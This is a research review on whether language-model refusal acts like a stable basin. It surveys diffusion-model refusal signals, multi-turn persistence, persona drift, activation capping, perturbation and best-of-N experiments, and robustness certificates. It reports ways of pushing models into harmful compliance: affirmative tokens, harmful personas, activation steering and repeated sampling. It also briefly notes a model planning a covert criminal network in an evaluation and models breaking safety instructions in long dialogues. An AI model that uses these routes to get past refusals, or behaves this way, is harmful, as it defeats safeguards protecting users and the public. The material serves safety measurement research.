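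In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tracked refusal words through the steps of two diffusion models, LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B. They counted a refusal signal if such a word was ever the top prediction at one of the first 16 positions. They also measured persistence, the longest run of steps for which refusal words stayed above a minimum probability before the model filled the position.

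| | Refusal signal appeared | Refusal word committed | Average persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, harmful answers | 98% | 4.1% | 7.4 steps |
| LLaDA, safe answers | 100% | 98% | 21.3 steps |
| Dream, harmful answers | 96% | 2.0% | 4.9 steps |
| Dream, safe answers | 100% | 100% | 18.8 steps |

Wang and colleagues conclude that harmful answers often contain refusal signals that fade before the program commits them. The 98% and 96% figures are less impressive than they look, because a single appearance at any of 16 positions was enough to count, and Dream's list of refusal words included "really" and "information". The difference in persistence is better evidence. It is consistent with refusal briefly leading and then losing, but also with a weak signal that fluctuates around the threshold and was never likely to win.

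When the researchers forced the model to commit a refusal word that was already a top prediction, harmful answers became less common if they did so in the first few steps. In the base models, doing so after about step 8 made little difference. In another test, they fixed a whole refusing sentence in place before generation began. LLaDA's base version gave harmful answers to 86% of requests without the sentence, 8% with it at the start of the response and 42% with it three quarters of the way through.

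A diffusion model fills each blank using the text on both sides, so a sentence near the end can influence the beginning. In a left-to-right model, the sentence could affect only the text after it. The fixed sentence was also part of the response that the judge rated, which may account for some of the apparent improvement.

*Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (2026) reports that successive generation steps tend to suppress unsafe output, though not completely. *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models* finds that one affirmative token at an intermediate step can steer the remaining steps towards a harmful response, even in a model with safety training. The two findings are compatible if the model can revise its predictions until they are committed, and committed tokens then make the rest of the response more likely to be consistent with them.

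Training can teach a model to stop after it has started a harmful response. *A2D* trains diffusion models to produce an end-of-text token wherever harmful content arises, at any position and any step. Like recovery training in left-to-right models, this teaches the model how to respond to harmful text. Stopping avoids further harm, but it doesn't return the model to the refusal it would otherwise have written.

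Rahimi and colleagues also find harmful responses that show what they call incomplete internal recovery, which appears in an internal signal but not in the text. In the double well without noise, a state that starts to move back towards 1 always reaches it given enough time, so a recovery that stops partway needs further explanation. Generation may have ended too soon, or the harmful tokens already generated may have acted as a constant push against the return.

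An experimenter could test the second explanation by letting the program erase committed tokens. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proposes a defence that masks suspect tokens again so that the model can re-predict them, but also steers the activations. Remasking without steering would be a cleaner test. If partial recoveries then became complete, the committed text had been limiting them.

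## Do long conversations settle into refusing or complying?

When each time step is a whole turn, a user normally writes part of each update. To study the model alone, researchers have it rework its own text repeatedly or talk to a copy of itself. The results often settle into stable patterns, but very little of this evidence is about refusal.

### Patterns that repeat

Paraphrase cycles are the most regular of these patterns. Wang and colleagues scored them with

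τ = 1 − average of d(T_i, T_(i−2))

where T_i is the text after round i, and d is 0 for identical texts and 1 for completely different ones. The score was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5 7B. A text that had stopped changing would also score 1, so the clearer evidence is that even-numbered versions resembled each other and so did odd-numbered ones. The cycle continued when the researchers chose among four prompts at random or alternated between four models.

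However, they generated ten candidates in each round and kept the most probable one, which removes much of the randomness of ordinary sampling. They also link the cycles to reversible tasks such as paraphrasing, where the original text is also a valid paraphrase of the new one. Refusing a request is not reversible in this sense, so there is little reason to expect the same mechanism.

Conversations between copies of a model converge more loosely. For its May 2025 system card on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic connected two copies with open-ended instructions such as "You have complete freedom". At least 90% of the conversations soon turned to consciousness, and by turn 30 most had moved on to spiritual themes, often with emojis or near-silence. Across 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation. When the copies could end the conversation, they did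 so after about seven turns, before the spiritual phase, so reaching this "spiritual bliss" state depended partly on the copies having to continue.

The same state appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety evaluations, where the model had a specific and sometimes harmful task. In one example, Claude began by planning a covert criminal network and ended with a few lines of Buddhist-style verse. A long conversation can therefore end in neither refusal nor compliance, even if a single response must be one or the other.

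Other models settle into different patterns. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of later tests of this kind, lists performativity as the most common topic for Claude Opus 4.6 and the conversation itself as the most common for Haiku 4.5. According to the forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, copies of GPT-5.2 tend to start engineering projects.

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) compared models more systematically, using 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They converted each reply to a vector of 384 numbers and subtracted the average for its topic. When models debated copies of themselves, their replies started in a shared region, then moved to different regions for different models. This also happened when the copies had neutral roles instead of opposing ones, and repeated runs of selected models ended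 in similar places.

Their numerical test of separation is weaker than it looks. For each model A, they divided the mean squared distance between its endpoints and those of the nearest other model B by the spread of A's own endpoints. They took values above 1 as a sign of separate regions. But this ratio always equals

S = 1 + W_B/W_A + ‖μ_A − μ_B‖²/W_A

where W is a model's spread and μ is the centre of its endpoints. It exceeds 1 even if the two sets overlap completely, and equals 2 if they also have the same spread. The published scores ran from 1.50 to 4.08, and half were below 2. The plotted trajectories and the repeated runs are better evidence.

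When two different models debated, their endpoints were on average 23.6% closer together than when each debated a copy of itself. Claude Haiku moved 27% of the way towards its partner's usual region, and GPT-4.1 nano moved 67%. A partner acts like a constant push, which can shift an attractor without removing it. An experimenter could test for attraction by replacing the partner with a copy of the model halfway through and checking whether the model returned to its usual region.

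### Disturbing a loop

*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) measured how much inserted text it takes to move a settled exchange. In most of the experiments, GPT-4o mini processed its own output for 30 steps, and a program inserted between 5 and 400 tokens at a chosen step. Kaplanski converted the last 4,000 characters of the transcript to a vector, grouped the vectors into clusters, and treated the clusters as candidate basins.

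In the main version, the model repeatedly continued a text. The program appended each continuation but kept only the last 12,000 characters. Injecting about 40 tokens that read like a natural continuation was enough to make half of the runs end in a different cluster, and larger injections raised this share to about 67%. But because of random sampling, two undisturbed runs from the same prompt also ended in different clusters about 35% of the time. After subtracting this 35%, the largest effect was about 32 percentage points.

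Kaplanski counted an escape only if a run changed cluster right after the injection and also finished outside its original cluster, because a different final cluster alone doesn't show that the injection had a lasting effect. With 400 tokens, 36% of runs met this standard. Only about 16% met a stricter one, which required the run to finish in the same cluster it had entered after the injection.

When the program kept the full history instead, the escape rate reached 50% at around 400 tokens and 75% to 80% at 1,500. With the full history, the model reads the injected text again at every step, so a lasting change does not require a second basin. With limited memory, the program deletes the injected text after 10 to 15 steps, so this setup better tests whether the new state can sustain itself. Most runs did not stay in the new cluster.

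Very large injections cause a measurement problem. The measuring window is 4,000 characters, or about 1,000 tokens, so an injection of 1,500 tokens fills it and the run can change cluster before the model has written anything. In these experiments, 96% of runs "moved" at first, and Kaplanski attributes about half of an odd dip in the strict measure at high doses to this timing.

The rule for updating the transcript changed the results even more than the amount of memory:

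| Loop | How the program updates the state | Runs that switched cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Append, natural continuation injected | Adds the model's output to the transcript | Up to 67% |
| Append, off-topic text injected | Same | 22–26% |
| Replace, overwritten | Keeps only the injected text | Nearly all |
| Replace, shown only | Shows the model the injected text but keeps only the model's output | 12–32% |
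| Dialogue, off-topic text injected | Adds each turn with a speaker label | 62% after 5 tokens |

The overwritten loops switched because the experimenter had replaced their entire state, so they are not evidence of how strongly the model resists switching. The dialogue result matters most for chat models but is the hardest to interpret. Larger injections had little further effect, which suggests that dialogue runs may diverge regardless of what the program injects. The 35% floor comes from append loops and might not apply to dialogue runs.

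### Why the noise floor matters

Showing that a disturbance moved a conversation out of a basin requires a comparison with undisturbed conversations, using the same measure. Kaplanski's formal definition of switching compares a run's final cluster with its own cluster before the injection, while the floor compares two separate runs. Off-topic text produced less switching than this floor, which suggests that the two measures aren't equivalent. A closer comparison would measure how often an undisturbed run leaves its own cluster over the same steps.

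With refusal as the outcome, the floor depends on the refusal probability q. Two undisturbed runs give different outcomes with probability 2q(1 − q). If a disturbance changes the refusal probability to q′, a disturbed run and an undisturbed one differ with probability q(1 − q′) + q′(1 − q). In each row below, the disturbance lowers the refusal probability by 40 percentage points:

| Refusal probability before and after | Two undisturbed runs differ | Disturbed and undisturbed runs differ | Apparent effect |
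|---|---|---|---|
| 90% → 50% | 18% | 50% | 32 points |
| 70% → 30% | 42% | 58% | 16 points |
| 50% → 10% | 50% | 50% | None |

Counting disagreements can therefore hide a large effect on borderline requests, which are the most useful for locating a basin boundary. Comparing the two refusal rates avoids this problem.

Claims of recovery also need a baseline, as in the activation-swapping experiments, because the model will go back to refusing at its usual rate if the effects of a disturbance simply wear off.

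### Drift from the assistant persona

Chat models sometimes drift from their usual manner during a conversation. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Assistant Axis*, using three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They averaged each model's activations over its ordinary answers, then subtracted the average over answers in which it played characters such as a ghost or a bard. The difference is a direction they call the Assistant Axis, and they tracked each model's position along it in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near their usual position when helping with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI.

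Lu and colleagues conclude that a reply's position depends mostly on the latest user message. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the previous one. If each turn pushed the model a little farther from where it was, the message should have predicted the movement much better. A gradual drift could therefore come from a gradual change in what the user writes, although the user is also responding to the model.

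Drift matters for compliance because models were more likely to answer harmful questions when they were far from the assistant end of the axis. Lu and colleagues assigned the model a role, asked an unrelated question, and then asked a harmful one. The first reply's position on the axis correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52. The content of the role also mattered, since a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel even though both were about equally far from the assistant.

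To hold a model near its usual position, they used activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of activation h along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If v has length 1 and τ is 5, the rule moves an activation at 3 up to 5 and leaves one at 7 unchanged. Capping activations in 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B, or 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a harmful persona, with no overall loss on four tests of ability.

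Capping imposes a limit that the model did not have, so its success isn't evidence of a natural basin of attraction. Steering models towards the assistant end of the axis made refusals only slightly more common, and only in some models, so that end isn't a refusal region either. Most of the improvement came from models giving harmless answers on the same subject.

### Refusal across turns

The paraphrase cycles, model-to-model conversations and recursive loops show that stable patterns exist, but none of these experiments measured whether a conversation settles into refusing. Lu and colleagues came closer by measuring harmful answers, but their conversations about harmful requests lasted only two turns.

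*Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) provides the most direct evidence. Simhi, Barez and colleagues gave three open models a series of questions from two refusal test sets and recorded whether they refused each one. On one set, SORRY-Bench, the models refused 90% of the time after refusing the previous question and answered 67% of the time after answering the previous one, averaged over the models.

If only the previous reply matters, these two rates determine what happens later:

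| Turns later | Chance of refusal, starting from a refusal | Chance of refusal, starting from an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 33% |
| 3 | 81% | 63% |
| 5 | 78% | 72% |
| 10 | 77% | 76% |

The difference is multiplied by 0.57 each turn, which is the sum of the two rates minus 1. Such a conversation never settles permanently but alternates between runs of refusals averaging 10 turns and runs of answers averaging 3, so the two states are metastable at best. Simhi and colleagues found that replies two and three turns back also had some influence on the next reply, so the real difference may fade more slowly.

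Much of this persistence may come from the questions. The researchers ordered them so that neighbouring questions were similar, and even a model with no memory would tend to make the same decision on similar questions. When they shuffled the questions, the persistence largely disappeared. They also compared Llama 3.1 8B's replies to the same question after a refusal and after an answer. A previous refusal raised the chance of another by 17 percentage points on SORRY-Bench and by 5 on Do-Not-Answer. The corresponding differences in the main experiment, averaged over three models, were 57 and 59 points.

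Simhi and colleagues attribute the persistence to a "geometric trap", because the average activations for refusals and answers were 34° to 67° apart, much farther apart than those for correct and hallucinated answers. However, shuffling removed most of the persistence and left the angles about the same, so a wide angle is not enough to keep a model refusing.

Undesirable content in real conversations also persists only weakly from one turn to the next. Johnson and Huo analysed 207,443 chatbot replies to 19 people who had reported psychological harm. The correlation between the labels of successive replies was 0.09, compared with −0.07 after shuffling. In a two-state process like the one in the table, it would be 0.57. Undesirable content was more likely when it made up a larger share of the conversation so far, while the conversation's length had no clear effect. This could mean that undesirable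 content leads to more of it, or just that some users and subjects elicit it throughout.

Lee (2025), in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, proposed a formula for refusal in long conversations, based on a single 86-turn dialogue. The model in that dialogue answered most questions normally but repeatedly refused to analyse its own provider or its policies. Lee describes the tendency to refuse as

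P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(A − C)))

where A is the pressure from safety rules and company policy, C is the model's competence at the task, and β sets how sharply refusal responds to the difference. If β is 2, P is 12% when C exceeds A by 1 and 88% when A exceeds C by 1.

Lee calls this account phenomenological, meaning it describes the observed behaviour and makes no claim about the computation behind it. The formula is hard to test because A and C are inferred from the conversation, including the responses they are supposed to explain. By itself, the formula is a soft threshold with no memory. The refusals in the dialogue tracked the subject under discussion, which could happen without one refusal causing the next.

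A small exploratory experiment suggests that a model can switch suddenly from following its instructions to breaking them. It tested Llama 3.1 70B in 26 long dialogues, 14 with an instruction never to use contractions and 12 with safety instructions. The model broke its instructions in 21 dialogues, and the change looked abrupt in 20 of those, most often around turn 10. But a reply either contains a contraction or it doesn't, so the first violation would look abrupt under almost any mechanism. A constant 7% chance of violation per turn would produce about half of first violations by turn 10. Variability often rises as a system approaches a tipping point, but the experiment found no such rise before the change. All 12 safety dialogues ended in violations, so there were no successful ones for comparison.

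A model that can end a conversation can settle it permanently, but only because the program then stops accepting messages. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 this option with 850 simulated users, the model was most likely to end conversations involving harmful requests, privacy violations or sexual content. Jordan found that when a conversation continued, an earlier refusal made later compliance more likely in some model families and less likely in others.

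## How can the depth of a basin be measured?

A refusal could be called "deep" if even a well-aimed push has to be large to change it, if most random pushes fail to change it, or if ordinary sampling rarely leads to compliance. A model could do well on one of these properties and badly on another. Researchers who study ecosystems, power grids and the climate have also had to distinguish these properties, and most of the measures below come from their work.

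| Measure | Question | What an experimenter needs |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest disturbance | How small a push can change the outcome? | Access to the activations and a search over directions |
| Basin stability | What share of random pushes leave the outcome unchanged? | A chosen distribution of pushes, with one run for each |
| Escape rate | How often does sampling noise alone change the outcome? | Many samples, preferably at several temperatures |
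| Recovery curve | How does the chance of recovery fall as pushes get larger? | Runs at each of several sizes |

### Aimed and random pushes

Klinshov, Nekorkin and Kurths (2015), in *Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems*, search for the smallest disturbance in two stages. They first push the state away from the attractor until it no longer returns, and locate the basin boundary by repeated halving. They then move along the boundary in small steps towards the attractor until the distance stops falling. This requires a smooth boundary, and the search can stop at a point that is only locally closest. Starting from many points helps, but the result is always an upper limit because the search may have missed a smaller disturbance, whereas a lower limit requires a proof, or certificate.

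Basin stability is much easier to estimate. Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, draw T starting states at random from a chosen region, run the system from each, and count the number M that reach the attractor:

S = M/T, with standard error √(S(1 − S)/T)

With 500 runs, the standard error of S is at most about 0.022, however many dimensions the system has. The drawback is that S depends on the region the pushes are drawn from. In the double well, with the state at 1, every push of less than 1 in either direction is harmless, so S is 100% if all the pushes are that small. S falls to 83% if the pushes range evenly up to 1.5 in either direction, and to 67% if they range evenly up to 3.

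The speed at which a system recovers from small pushes is not a reliable measure of how large a push it can withstand. In a simple model of the Amazon, Menck and colleagues show that as the climate gets drier, the forest's basin shrinks, even though the forest regrows from small losses exactly as fast as before. A large clearing could then turn it into savanna without any earlier slowdown in regrowth.

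For a language model, the outcome after a push is random. *Stochastic basins of attraction and generalized committor functions* (Lindner and Hellmann, 2018) extends basin stability to noisy systems by averaging a probability of return over the pushes. For refusal, this would be the average of q(s') over the states s' that the pushes produce. One continuation per push is enough, because each continuation ends in refusal with probability q(s'). An experimenter with 1,000 continuations can therefore test 1,000 different pushes instead of estimating q precisely after only ten.

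If every run returns, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which is too low. *Deciphering the imprint of topology on nonlinear dynamical network stability* (2016) corrects this by adding one imaginary run that counts as half a success and half a failure. With 200 returns out of 200, the estimate becomes 99.75% and the standard error about 0.35 percentage points.

*Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems* (Morr, Kuehn and Datseris, 2025) defines a finite-time version of basin stability that counts only states that get close to the attractor within a set time. This version suits refusal better, since a response that returns to refusing after three pages of harmful instructions has recovered too late to be useful.

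### Wide on average, thin in one direction

Suppose a person is standing in the middle of a round field with a radius of 100 metres. A wedge-shaped ravine, 5° wide, cuts into the field from the edge, and its tip is one metre from the person's feet. A 50-metre push in a random direction lands the person in the ravine 1.4% of the time, so basin stability is 98.6%. The smallest dangerous push is one metre, but twenty random 50-metre pushes from the centre would all be harmless about three times in four.

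In a space with many dimensions, a basin can have this property even without a ravine. Suppose the boundary is a flat surface one unit away, and everything beyond it leads to compliance. The table shows how often a push in a random direction crosses the boundary.

| Length of the push | In 2 dimensions | In 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | Practically never |
| 10 | 47% | Less than 1 time in 10 billion |
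| 20 | 48% | 0.07% |
| 64 | 50% | 16% |

With 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama 3.1 8B, a researcher who tried 500 random pushes of length 20 would have about a 70% chance of seeing no change of outcome from any of them, although an aimed push of length 1 would reach the boundary. Klinshov and colleagues give a general rule for pushes slightly longer than σ, the length of the smallest push that can escape the basin. In N dimensions, the share of pushes of length r that escape grows roughly as (r − σ)^((N−1)/2). With 21 dimensions, halving the excess length, r − σ, cuts that share about a thousandfold. They conclude that estimating σ from random pushes is hopeless in high dimensions.

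A basin can be even more lopsided than this. *Resilience of dynamical systems* (2021) describes a system with two stable states whose basins are both infinitely wide, yet rescaling can bring the boundary between the basins as close to the stable states as one likes.

A recovery curve shows the average of q(s') for pushes of each size. It gives more detail than basin stability, which is a single average of the curve, weighted by how common each size is. But the curve also averages over directions, which can hide a sharp boundary. If the distance to the boundary is spread evenly between 1 and 5 across directions, the curve falls in a straight line between those sizes, even if the outcome flips abruptly in every direction. It is therefore better to keep a separate curve for each direction. The plateau-breaking angle is a related measure, but it tracks later activations instead of the outcome.

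Irregular boundaries cause a different problem. *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (Schultz, 2016) examines systems with fractal boundaries and "riddled" basins, in which every state that returns to the attractor has states arbitrarily close to it that lead elsewhere. Basin stability can be high in a riddled basin even though the smallest disturbance needed to leave it is zero.

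### Escape from a repetition loop

Sampling noise needs no experimenter to push anything. Farid studied it in repetition loops, where a model writes the same phrase again and again. At each step of a loop, the token that continues the repetition has the highest score, or logit. If only one other token competes with it, and its score is lower by Δ, the chance of sampling the competitor is

1/(1 + exp(Δ/T)) ≈ exp(−Δ/T)

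This has the same form as the law for a particle escaping over a barrier, with the logit gap Δ as the barrier height and the temperature T as the noise level. Unlike the particle, which needs many small kicks to climb the barrier, a model can leave the loop in a single draw.

As a toy case, suppose the gap is always 5 and the loop lasts for 200 tokens.

| Temperature | Chance of leaving at each token | Chance of leaving within 200 tokens |
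|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.67% | 74% |
| 0.7 | 0.079% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 0.0045% | 0.9% |

Lowering the temperature by 30% makes an exit more than eight times less likely at each token.

Farid had GPT-2 and Pythia-160M continue 40 prompts with greedy decoding for 320 tokens, and 37 of each model's runs ended in a loop. Because the text of a loop is fixed, the scores from one greedy run give the exact chance of staying in it at any temperature. At low temperatures, the logarithm of the escape probability fell linearly with 1/T, and the slope typically matched the measured gap to within 6% or 7%. The sampling formula almost guarantees this match. It would also appear if the model were choosing between "big" and "large", so it is weak evidence that a loop is an attractor.

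The change in the gap over time is better evidence. In GPT-2, the median smallest gap in a cycle rose from 0.36 in the second cycle of the loop to 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of leaving through a single competitor therefore falls from 33% in the second cycle to 0.07% in the twentieth. Each repetition makes the prefix stronger evidence that the text repeats, so the well deepens while the model is in it, whereas the barrier in the double well is fixed.

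In most loops the gaps eventually levelled off, so a model that kept writing long enough would always escape them. Whether a loop seems permanent therefore depends on how long one watches. The median temperature at which a GPT-2 loop had a 50% chance of surviving was 0.67 for one cycle and 0.40 for 1,024 cycles. The basins were deeper in larger models. In the Pythia family, the median gap after levelling off rose from 3.0 at 70 million parameters to 4.8 at one billion.

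### Why refusal is harder to measure

A loop has only one correct next token, so Farid counts any other token as an exit. That test doesn't work for refusals, because a refusal can be worded in many ways and choosing a less likely token usually leads to a different refusal. For example, the gap between "can't" and "cannot" doesn't measure how close the model is to complying.

Even with loops, a model can leave a particular loop without leaving the larger region of repetitive text. When Farid raised the temperature whenever a loop began, the share of texts that ended in an exact loop fell from 68% to 6%, but 94% of the texts were still repetitive. An experimenter who measured refusal by its exact wording would make the same mistake by counting a reworded refusal as an escape from refusal.

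The equivalent of an exit from refusal is a token that makes compliance the likelier outcome. Its probability at prefix s is

e(s) = Σ p(a|s), over all tokens a with q(s+a) < 1/2

In the earlier example with three possible first tokens, only token B qualifies, so e(s) is 8%. Calculating e(s) for a real response requires estimating q after every plausible next token, and the result changes from one position to the next. Some responses may also reach compliance only through several slightly unusual tokens in a row, none of which would count as an exit by itself.

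For a whole response, the martingale bound that limits late reversals gives a shortcut. The compliance probability c = 1 − q is a martingale, like q, if every response counts as either refusal or compliance. Suppose c is 0.02 at the start, and stop each response at the moment c first reaches 0.5, or at its end if that never happens. The average of c at the stopping points is still 0.02. If a fraction f of responses reach 0.5, they contribute at least 0.5f to that average, so

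f ≤ 0.02/0.5 = 0.04

Every compliant response must also reach 0.5 at some point, because c ends at 1, so f is at least 0.02. Between 2% and 4% of undisturbed responses therefore cross the boundary, whatever the mechanism. Because the compliance rate already determines the chance of crossing to within a factor of two, measuring that chance separately would add little. The bound does not apply to disturbed responses, because the disturbance itself can change c.

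### Many samples of a safe model

A model with a low compliance rate is unlikely to comply in any one sample, but it can still be likely to comply at least once in many. If the compliance rate c is 0.02, the chance of at least one compliant answer in 50 independent samples is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%. That chance comes from sampling the same distribution 50 times, not from anything pushing the model out of a basin.

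This calculation applies to one request. Results averaged over many requests can be quite different. The table shows how many requests get at least one compliant answer in three sets that each have an average compliance rate of 2%.

| How the 2% is distributed | 1 sample | 50 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request at 2% | 2% | 64% | Nearly 100% |
| Rates spread widely, many close to zero | 2% | 31% | 61% |
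| 2% of requests at 100%, the others at zero | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The middle row uses a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for describing how probabilities vary, with parameters α = 0.2 and β = 9.8. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this family to predict the results of many attempts from a few. For a large number of attempts N, the share of requests with at least one success is approximately

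1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The smaller α is, the more requests have rates close to zero and the more slowly the total grows. With 100 adversarial attempts per request, the method predicted the result of 1,000 attempts with an average error of under 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simple baseline.

Feng and colleagues also found that one type of attempt succeeded less often than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. The ranking of two models by depth of refusal could likewise reverse with more tries, so comparing them on a single response to each request could be misleading.

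*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines the power laws that earlier researchers had found in success rates averaged over many problems or requests. Differences in success rate between requests can explain these power laws. For one request, the chance of no success shrinks exponentially with the number of tries, but the average chance across requests shrinks more slowly because the requests with the lowest success rates come to dominate it.

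Extrapolation depends heavily on those requests, which a small sample describes worst. In 100 samples, a compliance rate of one in a million looks the same as zero. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) report in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that the standard ways of fitting these curves have statistical flaws that hurt predictions when data are scarce. They recommend giving more of the sampling budget to the hardest problems, where successes are rare.

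Angell and colleagues avoid extrapolation by sampling from their steered copy of the model. From k of its responses, they estimate

c ≈ (1/k) Σ [p(x_i)/p'(x_i)] h(x_i)

where p and p' are the probabilities that the original and the copy give to response x_i, and h is 1 if the judge calls the response harmful and 0 otherwise. If the copy is a thousand times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a success. The method can estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Ordinary sampling would find no harmful answer at all in 500 tries about 95% of the time.

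This method works only for models whose weights are available. The steered copy must also produce the same kinds of harmful answer as the original, or the estimate will usually be too low. To keep the two close, Angell and colleagues can use the copy for only the first few tokens and let the original model write the rest. The same samples could give both the escape rate and a measure of recovery, because the unweighted share that ends in refusal is the average of q after a disturbed opening, which is a point on the recovery curve.

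Angell and colleagues also used their estimates for 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict how likely the other 70% were to include a request with a harm probability above a given level. The predictions were accurate, but the split was random, so both groups contained rewordings of the same original requests. Predicting results for requests about new subjects would be harder.

### Do the measures agree?

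The four measures can disagree even in the double well. If everything happens twice as fast, so that x' = 2(x − x³), the boundary stays at 0 and each push still ends in the same place, so the smallest disturbance and basin stability don't change. But the barrier is twice as high, and with noise of intensity 0.06 the average wait before an escape rises from about 290 time units to about 9,200.

The opposite can happen too. In a predator–prey model that Morr and colleagues studied, the two populations coexist in a cycle. As one parameter changed, the cycle grew until it touched the edge of its basin and vanished. Just before that, the smallest disturbance that could push the system out of the basin must have been close to zero, yet basin stability stayed well above zero until it dropped suddenly. In their model of the Atlantic's circulation, however, basin stability declined steadily to zero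 and would have given a warning.

Which direction of push is more dangerous can also depend on the measure. Klinshov and colleagues tested a pendulum under a constant force. When the force was strong, the smallest dangerous push was negative, but the pendulum recovered from a larger share of negative pushes than positive ones.

For refusal, the escape rate is the only measure with extensive data. Angell and colleagues estimated it for hundreds of requests and five models, but at a single temperature, so their results cannot show how the rate depends on the noise. Partial recovery curves exist for responses that begin with unsafe text, but the shortest unsafe start in the Self-ReSET tests was 50 tokens, so the curves omit the small disturbances where a boundary might lie. Finlayson and colleagues pushed one token's activation just far enough to reach the suspected refusal basin, but they did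 this for only one harmless question and in a direction chosen in advance. The safety score that Peng and colleagues proposed resembles basin stability, but it applies to changes in the model's weights. None of these studies measured basin stability for a response or compared two of the measures on the same requests.

A comparison would need one open model with fixed sampling settings and perhaps 100 requests, from plainly harmful to borderline. For each request, the experimenter would estimate the compliance rate at three temperatures with a steered copy. They would then push the activation at the response's first token in 200 random directions, at five lengths per direction, and sample one continuation after each push. These 100,000 continuations would give basin stability and a recovery curve, with a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points for each request at each length. A search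 like that of Klinshov and colleagues would then look for the smallest push that makes compliance more likely than refusal.

Ranking the 100 requests by each measure would show whether depth is one property or several. The rankings will probably agree somewhat under any mechanism, because a request that the model already answers 40% of the time will look shallow on every measure. It is therefore more useful to compare requests with similar compliance rates. If the smallest push still varied widely among them, and also predicted which refusals withstood a different kind of disturbance, such as replacing a few words, it would measure something that repeated sampling cannot.

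## What would a deep basin guarantee about robustness?

Even if every refusal that researchers tested lay in a deep basin, an adversary could still find a disturbance that they had not tried. Ruling this out takes a certificate, a proof that covers every disturbance of a stated kind and size. For refusal, it would have the form

q(s') ≥ 1 − ε for every s' within distance r of s

A certificate therefore has to state what counts as a disturbance, how to measure its size, how large r is, and which outcome it preserves. The choice of outcome matters more for text than for a simple classifier. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) studies tampering with training data and distinguishes stability from validity. Stability means that no token of the response changes, and validity means that the tampering cannot produce a targeted harmful output. If the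 first word of a harmless response changes from "You" to "To", stability is lost, but validity may still hold.

A basin's measured depth does not guarantee robustness, because an adversary can choose disturbances that the experimenter did not test. Even if a refusal survives 1,000 random disturbances, an adversary needs only one that overcomes it. Experimenters can search for the smallest disturbance that does so, but the search can miss a smaller one.

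### Bounds on how far layers stretch a push

The simplest certificate uses a Lipschitz bound. A function is L-Lipschitz if it never increases the distance between two inputs by more than a factor of L. Suppose the highest-scoring next token leads every other token by g, and each token's score is an L-Lipschitz function of the activation. A push of length δ can lower the leader's score by at most Lδ and raise a rival's by at most Lδ. The leader therefore stays ahead if 2Lδ is less than g, which gives a certified radius of

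r = g/(2L)

The constants of successive layers multiply. The table assumes 32 layers, a gap of 6, and a constant of 1 for the final step from activation to scores.

| Constant of each layer | Product over 32 layers | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1.1 | 21 | 0.14 |
| 1.2 | 342 | 0.009 |
| 1.5 | 431,000 | 0.000007 |

Even this covers only one token under greedy decoding. A whole refusal would need a certificate at every step.

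A basin can be deep even if its certified radius is small. In the double well, a state at 1 withstands any push towards 0 that is shorter than 1. But over four units of time, the rule stretches small gaps near 0 by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, so a bound on stretching that holds everywhere certifies pushes of only 0.018. Between 0.1 and 1.9, the final gap is at most 0.32 times the initial one. A push of up to 0.9 therefore changes the final state by at most 0.29, which is too little to move it out of the basin, so this local bound certifies all such pushes.

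Attention has no global bound on how sensitive its output is to its input. Suppose the current token has a query x, a single number, and two earlier tokens have keys and values of R and −R. The attention weights are proportional to exp(Rx) and exp(−Rx), so the output is R tanh(Rx). Its slope at x = 0 is R², which grows without limit as R increases. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reviews local bounds for attention and notes that they grow with both the length of the text and the size of the inputs.

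*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) considers this a minor problem in practice because a model has finitely many possible inputs, so their size is bounded. That is reasonable for text, but steering can add a vector of any length, and a finite bound can still be too large to use. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) derives a local bound that depends on how a head distributes its attention. On 5,000 images with 196 positions each, this bound was tighter than earlier ones for every head and layer of a vision model. Tighter bounds for each layer help, but they still have to be multiplied together to bound the whole model.

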